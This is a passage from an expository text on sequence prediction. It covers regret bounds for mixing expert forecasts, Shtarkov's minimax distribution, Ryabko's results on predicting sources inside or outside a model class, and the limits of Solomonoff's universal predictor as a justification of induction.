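A standard method keeps the regret under absolute loss close to this lower limit. As Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, explains, each expert gets a weight that shrinks exponentially with the loss it has accumulated. Let the weight of an expert with total loss $L_i$ be $e^{-\eta L_i}$ for some $\eta>0$, and forecast the weighted average of the experts' forecasts. The forecaster's loss at each step is then the weighted average of the experts' losses. By an inequality of Wassily Hoeffding, the total weight at each step shrinks by a factor of at most $e^{-\eta\ell+\eta^2/8}$, where $\ell$ is the forecaster's loss at that step. The total weight starts at $N$ and never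 falls below any single expert's weight, so for every expert,

$$L \le L_i + \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta n}{8},$$

where $L$ is the forecaster's total loss. With the best choice of $\eta$, the regret is at most $\sqrt{(n/2)\ln N}$. For two experts and 10,000 tosses, that is 59, compared with the lower limit of 40.

Under absolute loss, sublinear regret is possible, but bounded regret is not, even against two experts. Forecasters who must name the next symbol, without stating a probability or choosing at random, can't guarantee sublinear regret. An adversary can make every guess wrong, while one of the two constant experts is right at least half the time, so the regret is at least $n/2$. Merhav and Feder explain that randomization solves this problem.

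### The smallest worst-case regret

With infinitely many experts, such as one for every possible coin, $\ln N$ gives no bound. Yuri Shtarkov found the predictor with the smallest worst-case regret under log-loss for any set of experts, as Merhav and Feder report. For each string of length $n$, take the highest probability that any expert gives it, and add these up over all strings:

$$C_n = \sum_{x_{1:n}} \max_\theta \rho_\theta(x_{1:n}),$$

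where $\theta$ labels the experts. The sum is usually greater than 1, because different experts are best on different strings. Dividing each maximum by $C_n$ gives a probability distribution, and its regret against the best expert is exactly $\ln C_n$ on every string. No predictor can do better on all of them, since raising the probability of one string means lowering that of another.

When the comparison class contains coins of every bias and the sequence is two tosses long, the best coin in hindsight for 00 or 11 always lands the same way and gives the string probability 1. For 01 or 10, it is the fair coin, which gives the string probability 1/4. These four probabilities sum to $C_2 = 2.5$. Shtarkov's distribution divides each of them by $C_2$, so it gives 00 and 11 probability 0.4 each and 01 and 10 probability 0.1 each. Its regret is 0.92 nats on every string. Laplace's rule gives 00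 a probability of 1/3, for a regret of 1.10 nats, and 01 a probability of 1/6, for a regret of 0.41 nats.

For coin tosses, the smallest worst-case regret, $\ln C_n$, grows like $\tfrac12\ln n$. After 1,000 tosses it is about 3.7 nats, slightly below the 4.0 nats of Krichevsky's variant of Laplace's rule. For smooth families with $k$ parameters, it grows like $\tfrac k2\ln n$. Merhav and Feder point out that expected excess loss grows at the same rate when the source is in the family, so dropping the assumption of a source adds only a constant in these families. For richer classes, the difference between worst-case regret and expected excess loss can be much larger.

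$C_n$ also shows why the smallest worst-case regret is below $\ln N$ when the $N$ experts are similar. If each expert is equally likely to have produced a string, $C_n$ is $N$ times the probability of correctly guessing which one did. For a single toss, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are nearly impossible to tell apart, and the smallest worst-case regret is 0.01 nats, compared with $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the experts include one for every possible string, then $C_n = 2^n$ and regret grows linearly with $n$. To keep regret sublinear, we therefore have to restrict the set of experts, just as we had to restrict the set of sources.

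Shtarkov's method requires knowing $n$ in advance. Its distribution for two tosses gives 00 a probability of 0.4, but its distribution for three tosses gives sequences starting with 00 a total probability of 0.397, so no single predictor can produce both. Krichevsky's rule works for every $n$, and its worst-case excess loss is only a constant higher.

### Matching the best predictor in a class

Ryabko (2011), in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction Problem*, combines the two approaches. There is a source, but it may lie outside the class, and we can use the members of the class as predictors. Ryabko asks whether one predictor can do each of the following:

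1. succeed on every source in the class;
2. succeed on every source on which some member of the class succeeds;
3. have an average excess at least as low as that of every member of the class in the long run, on any source whatsoever.

A predictor that achieves the third aim also achieves the second, and one that achieves the second also achieves the first. If success means strong merging, which requires agreement on all future events, the three problems have the same solutions. This is partly because strong merging is transitive, so if $\rho$ merges with $\nu$ and $\nu$ merges with the source, then $\rho$ merges with the source. There is also no partial success to match, because the largest disagreement about future events almost surely tends to 0 or 1.

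If success means sublinear excess log-loss, the first problem can have a solution when the second doesn't. One of Ryabko's examples is a set with a member for every infinite binary sequence $t$. At step $n$, this member gives the next symbol of $t$ probability $n/(n+1)$ if the data have agreed with $t$ so far, and after the first disagreement it gives both symbols probability 1/2. As a source, it soon departs from $t$, so a predictor that always gives both symbols probability 1/2 succeeds on it. The excess is about 3 nats after 1,000 symbols and grows like $0.69\ln n$. (Ryabko states a constant bound, which is too low, but the argument needs only sublinear growth.) As a predictor, the same member has a total loss of only $\ln(n+1)$ on $t$. Every deterministic sequence therefore has a member that succeeds on it, but no single predictor succeeds on all of them.

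If $n/(n+1)$ is replaced by 2/3, each member loses 0.405 nats per symbol on its own sequence. No member then succeeds on any deterministic sequence, and always assigning probability 1/2 solves the second problem. The third problem has no solution, because it would require a predictor to lose at most 0.405 nats per symbol on every sequence, and every predictor loses at least 0.693 on some sequence.

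| Class | Source in the class | Some member succeeds | Any source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any countable class | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All finite-memory sources | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The example with 2/3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| All stationary sources | Yes | No | No |

For stationary sources, Boris Ryabko's mixture solves the first problem. The 2011 paper proved that the third has no solution and left the second open. The second matters in practice because people may hope that some stationary model predicts stock prices or written texts well enough, even though few believe that either is exactly stationary.

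Ryabko and Ryabko (2015) show in *Predicting the outcomes of every process...* that every deterministic sequence, however irregular, has a stationary predictor that succeeds on it. The predictor for a sequence $x$ is a process driven by a counter, which moves from $j$ to $j+1$ with probability $j^2/(j+1)^2$ and otherwise returns to 1. When the counter is at $j$, the process outputs the $j$th symbol of $x$. The counter returns to 1 after 1.64 steps on average, so it has a stable long-run distribution, and starting it from that distribution makes the process stationary.

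The counter starts at 1 with probability $6/\pi^2$, or about 0.61. The probability that it then climbs to $n$ without a break is the product of the fractions $j^2/(j+1)^2$ up to $j=n-1$, which is $1/n^2$. If it does so, the process prints the first $n$ symbols of $x$. Its total log-loss on $x$ is therefore at most

$$2\ln n + \ln\frac{\pi^2}{6},$$

or 28.1 nats after a million symbols. A predictor that succeeded whenever some stationary predictor does would have to succeed on every deterministic sequence, which is impossible.

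The same proof works for the much smaller class of hidden Markov models with countably many states, where each symbol depends on an unseen state like the counter. Ryabko had conjectured in 2011 that the second problem has a solution for this class. The problem does have a solution for hidden Markov models with finitely many states.

A mixture of the class may not solve the third problem even when a solution exists. *Things Bayes can't do* starts with a coin that produces a 1 with probability 1/3. For each sequence in which the frequency of 1s approaches 1/3 fast enough, the class has a member that gives the coin's probabilities until the data first differ from that sequence, and predicts a third symbol, 2, forever after that. Each member loses about 637 nats per 1,000 symbols on its own sequence, and so does the coin, which isn't in the class.

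A Bayesian mixture over the class must divide its weight among all these sequences, because only members whose sequences match the data so far contribute to its probability. This adds about another 637 nats to its loss, for a total of 1,273. A predictor that gives each of the three symbols a probability of 1/3 would lose only 1,099. So the Bayesian mixture's regret is linear, although a mixture of the coin and two simple predictors for the other cases has sublinear regret. Such a class must be uncountable, since a mixture over a countable class has bounded regret against each member.

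This contrasts with Ryabko's theorem that if any predictor succeeds on every source in a class, some mixture over the class does too. Ryabko therefore recommends a class large enough to contain the source, even if no predictor can achieve sublinear excess on all of it. This advice guards against the failure just described, but a forecaster who doesn't know what the source might be can't tell whether a class is large enough.

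### How much optimality justifies

The class of computable rivals is countable, so $M$ avoids these difficulties. Whether this justifies induction depends on what we have to assume about the source, what is guaranteed, and whether $M$ counts as a method.

The usual way to guarantee that $M$ is reliable is to assume that the source is computable. Sterkenburg relates this assumption to the thesis that all of nature is computable, which is hard to evaluate. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that nature, as far as he knew, isn't "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". The sublinear criterion needs only a weaker assumption, that some computable predictor $\nu$ has sublinear excess on the source. Averaging the regret bound then shows that $M$'s excess is larger than $\nu$'s by at most a constant. $M$ therefore succeeds whenever some computable predictor does,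 which is why it can succeed on coins whose bias no program can compute.

The regret bound comes close to what Reichenbach wanted. On the sequence whose next symbol is always the one to which $M$ gives the lower probability, $M$ loses at least $n\ln 2$. The bound then implies that any computable rival loses at least $n\ln 2$, the loss from coin-tossing, minus a constant. A forecaster who relied on $M$ therefore missed nothing that a program could have found in the long run.

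However, the guarantee doesn't imply that any program will predict well, so it gives no reason to expect success. David Hume's question of why the future should resemble the past remains open. The guarantee also doesn't determine what to predict now. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that whether $M$ predicts another zero or a one after a long run of zeros can depend on the universal machine that defines it. All these versions of $M$ have the same kind of guarantee, with different constants. Optimality is a reason to prefer $M$ to any one program if we care about total log-loss over a very long run, but it doesn't determine which version to use.

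A more basic problem with the comparison is that we limited the rivals to computable predictors because those are the methods people can use, but $M$ isn't one of them. If we also admit uncomputable methods that a program can approximate in the limit, as it can $M$'s forecasts, then $M$ is no longer optimal, because the larger class contains both the sequence that defeats it and a rival that predicts this sequence perfectly. Sterkenburg's thesis shows that the same thing happens at every further level of uncomputability in the standard hierarchy.

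Solomonoff suggested treating $M$ as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. Such a method would have to stop each approximation at some point and issue a forecast. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which fails on some computable sequence. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of $M$ for some choice of machine and time limit, so the advice to approximate $M$ rules out no computable predictor.

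Neth argues that approximation also undermines the usual defence of $M$ against the charge that it is arbitrary. Different versions of $M$ almost surely come to agree as data accumulate, because each dominates the others. Computable approximations need not agree, since each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and another may give that sequence positive probability. For example, suppose one forecaster is certain that a coin is fair, and another gives equal weight to a fair coin and a two-headed one. If the coin keeps landing heads, the second becomes almost certain that it always will, while the first still gives this probability zero. The difference between their probabilities for that event approaches 1, although they have seen the same data.

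A computable predictor can still be optimal relative to a narrower set of rivals. If a program can list the rivals, their probabilities and their weights, it can compute the mixture, and the mixture's regret against a rival with weight $w$ is at most $\ln(1/w)$. All predictors with finite memory and rational probabilities form one such set. But every such set leaves out the computable rival that always assigns probability 1 to the symbol that is less likely under the mixture. On the sequence this rival predicts, the mixture's regret after $n$ symbols is at least $n\ln 2$.
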